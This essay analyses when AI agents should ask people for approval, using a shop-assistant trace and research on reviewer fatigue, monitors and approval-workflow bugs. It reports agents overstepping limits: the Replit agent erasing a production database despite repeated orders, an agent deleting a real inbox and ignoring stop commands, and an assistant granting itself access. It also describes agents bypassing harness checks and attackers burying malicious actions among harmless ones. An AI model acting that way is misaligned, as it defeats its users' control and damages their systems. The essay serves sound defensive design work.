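Wang and colleagues give a good reason to accept the first premise. A better model can read a request more carefully, but it can't supply facts that the user never stated, such as whether she minds a stranger seeing a file. Anthropic's experience fits this. When its classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed. Wang and colleagues also found no production system, as of April 2026, that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, which they took as a sign that people are indispensable. That argument is weaker now, because by August Anthropic had made such a check the default on most of its paid plans.

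The premise also justifies more prompts than the conclusion allows. Suppose two customers are called Anna Bell, and one of the three corrections changes the wrong Anna's order. The assistant had permission to edit orders, so no crossing check would stop it, but the employee didn't intend that change. Field Journal treats such ambiguity as a separate reason to ask, and suggests that the person should correct the detail instead of approving the attempt. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets developers either ask the user to confirm an action or let the user change its parameters.

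The second premise has some direct support from Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores what follows if people tire in a simple way. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. Suppose C is 25, one of the values Turan tried, and the employee supervises ten tasks like the 20-step one in a day.

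| When the harness asks | Prompts that day | Chance of catching a crossing at the last prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 200 | 20% |
| Every write | 60 | 30% |
| Each crossing | 30 | 90% |

These percentages follow entirely from the assumed curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. His simulation shows that asking about everything can be worse than asking about less, but not that asking rarely is best. With C at 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, compared with 22% at the best setting, which still sent her 72% of actions. About two-thirds of his 125 test actions needed approval or blocking, whereas the trace has three crossings in 20 steps.

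Attackers can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action behind many harmless ones, which anyone could do to the shop by filing tickets. In the simulation, this attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions, against a guard that sent most routine actions to a person.

Yan's experiment provides evidence on the other side. People who began by writing standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who decided on every action. Yet the rule writers blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, while the other group blocked about 60%. Most of the difference came from requests the rule writers approved when asked. Perhaps having written rules made them feel they had already made the important decisions. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, and 18 prompts may be too few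 for fatigue to matter. But the experiment shows that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better answers.

Fewer manual approvals don't necessarily mean less attention. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users may be watching the agent work instead of approving each action.

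The third premise is right about the trace, since a decision about `orders:write` settles three corrections at once. But it also settles every later correction in the session, so an employee who approves new authority may be approving actions she can't foresee. People seem reluctant to do this. In Yan's study, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Wang and colleagues found that only two of 21 systems had any way to reduce an agent's permissions after expanding them. The premise therefore holds best when the grant is narrow and ends with the task. It doesn't apply to the email, because sending one email gives the assistant no new authority.

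### Objections to asking at crossings

**Routine work constantly crosses trust boundaries.** A support assistant reads strangers' messages and sends data out of the shop in nearly every reply. If each reply counted as a crossing that needed approval, the employee would face as many prompts as under a rule requiring approval for every write.

But a reply is a crossing only if nobody has authorised that kind of reply. Once the shop declares that order details may go to the address on the customer's account, ordinary replies can go out without a prompt. Experience with coding agents suggests that such declarations can remove most prompts. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that letting actions run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The software company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10% of its auto mode sessions included a block. Each declaration is itself a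 standing approval, though, so somebody has to write it carefully.

**People draw the boundaries badly.** `orders:write` covers every order in the shop, the PocketOS token covered a whole account, and the working folder holds a key that nobody meant the assistant to have. A check at a badly drawn boundary doesn't trigger when it should.

This is the most serious objection. Asking about every write or every irreversible action also requires someone to classify actions, but it is usually easier to tell whether an action can be undone than whose permission it needs. The shop can reduce the risk by asking at irreversible steps as well as at crossings. This adds no prompts in the trace, because the only irreversible step there is already a crossing. In another run, it would catch a permanent deletion that the shop had wrongly declared routine.

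Software can also find some boundaries that aren't visible in any single call. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent made from which data, so it can detect when an innocent-looking report contains rows the user said must not leave. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their benchmark. When it could block actions, the share of one agent's attempts that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Real tools may leave gaps in such a record, and the monitor stops the action when it finds one.

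**People approve almost everything.** If most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, the employee probably wouldn't do better with three prompts.

She might do somewhat better, because a rare prompt that names the key or the source of the address gives her specific information to judge. But people in Yan's study often approved overreaching actions even when the prompts described them plainly, so a prompt shouldn't be the only safeguard against a serious crossing.

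Some crossings should always be refused, so they need no prompt. Anthropic's auto mode has a category of hard denials, such as sending secrets to outside services, that its classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The shop could treat the administrator key the same way, especially since the employee has no right to approve its use.

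### Who may approve

A person can approve only what she has the right to permit. The employee can approve the three corrections if correcting orders is part of her job, and she can approve the scope they require if the authorisation server confirms that her role includes it. She can't approve the export, because the shop never gave her administrator access. The harness should refuse the call instead of showing her an "Allow" button, since the decision belongs to someone else. If the export seems necessary, the harness should send a request to whoever manages the shop's systems.

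The customer's consent has limits too. Once the shop knows the request is hers, she can agree to have her order history sent to a new address, because it is her data. But her consent doesn't let her skip the shop's procedure for verifying addresses, and it doesn't cover the export, which contains every other customer's records.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an enterprise assistant that was supposed to file a request for access to a dashboard. The tester told it that the dashboard's owner was away and that a deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant called the permission system directly to grant the access itself. The article recommends letting such an agent submit only one request, for one named person and one dashboard, after that person has confirmed the details. The confirmation permits only the request,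 and a separate process decides whether to grant access.

The same problem arose in the Confluence case, where an employee clearly wanted her assistant to use another route but may not have been entitled to open one. A harness that has information only about what its user wants can't catch this. It also needs a list of who governs what, and PromptQL suggests sending each request to the owner of the outcome rather than to a general administrator's inbox. In the shop, requests about corrections and replies would go to the employee, and requests about keys would go to the systems manager. The answer also has to come from a person, so Biometric Update recommends that riskier approvals require something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint.

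### Where to enforce the decision

The rule "ask before you change anything" can go into the model's instructions, the harness or the service that receives the call.

Instructions are the weakest place to put an approval requirement. When the Replit agent erased a production database, its user had told it 11 times not to make changes, according to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. The agent decided that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. In another case, recounted by Yan, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Wang and colleagues found written policies in 14 production systems, and five of those systems relied on the model's own compliance. Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that usually follows them runs into the other checks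 less often.

A harness can enforce the rule in ordinary code, and it has more information than the service about the task and the source of each value, but its code can be wrong. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating tasks, by giving each the same request once with an approval and once with a rejection. In four of 59 comparable workflows, the action went ahead after the rejection. Three never checked the answer, so they sent a message to a customer, queued a video and published a post. The fourth followed its path for rejected requests but recorded the status as "Approved". All four had an approval step, so a reviewer who only checked for one would have passed them. The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps they could interpret, so the share may differ elsewhere.

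Agno, a framework for building agents, had a subtler fault. A user approved a bank transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. In all four test cases that began with an approval, Agno carried out the first transfer before it processed the user's new message.

The agent may also be able to bypass the harness's check. *Guarded Commits* (2026) uses the example of an agent that merges code into a protected branch. If the agent can reach the merge credential, it can call the service directly and skip the approval. So only a small program that checks for a valid approval should hold that credential. PromptQL likewise advises giving the agent a function that adds a proposal to a queue, and having a separate process carry out the proposal once somebody has approved it.

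The receiving service is the hardest layer to bypass because every route to the data ends there. But it usually lacks information about why a call was made or where an address came from. The best place for a check therefore differs for each crossing in the trace.

| Crossing | Best place to stop it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The grant of `orders:write` | The authorisation server | It issues the scope and can check who may approve it |
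| The export with the administrator key | The order service | The key works for any program that holds it until the service revokes it |
| The email to an address from a ticket | The harness | It can record where the address came from |

### When nobody is available

Many agents run overnight or on a schedule, with nobody to answer a prompt. Some have no approval step. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that only 2.78% of the public n8n workflows it examined had a person between the model's output and an outside action. It recommends that any approval step specify what happens after a timeout or when no one responds.

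If nobody responds to an approval request, the action shouldn't run. UT Austin's lecture states that a system must never treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. Emergencies can have their own route, with stronger proof of identity, fuller logging and a review afterwards. Anthropic applies a version of the no-response rule to Claude Code when it runs without a user interface. A blocked action doesn't run, and where the harness would otherwise return to manual approval, it ends the process because nobody is available to approve.

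Ending the process is safe but wastes the rest of the work. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an alternative for agents built on its platform, in which the workflow stores the pending action and waits for approval, for months if necessary, without keeping the agent running. The developer can set a time limit, which is seven days in Cloudflare's example. PromptQL recommends treating expired requests as rejected so that old proposals don't pile up.

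A long wait creates two problems. The facts may change before the approver returns, so the harness has to recheck them before it acts. The software also has to keep track of the pending action. Deng and colleagues found that CrewAI, another framework for building agents, recorded approvals correctly after certain pauses but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It blocked all 672 rejected ones. Failing to carry out an approved action is safer than carrying out a rejected one, but an employee who approves a correction and later finds the old address on the parcel may start looking for ways around the system.

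Suppose the shop's assistant works through the tickets at night. It can do all 14 reads but can't obtain `orders:write`, so it attaches the three corrections to their orders as proposals. When the order service rejects the administrator key, the assistant leaves a note for the systems manager. It drafts the email but doesn't send it, and the harness marks the address as coming from a ticket. In the morning, the employee finds the three corrections in one request and the email in another.

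One of those parcels may be due to leave at 6 a.m., before anyone arrives. The shop could decide in advance that the assistant may put a parcel on hold overnight but may not change its address. A needless hold delays a delivery by a day, and the employee can release the parcel once she has read the ticket.
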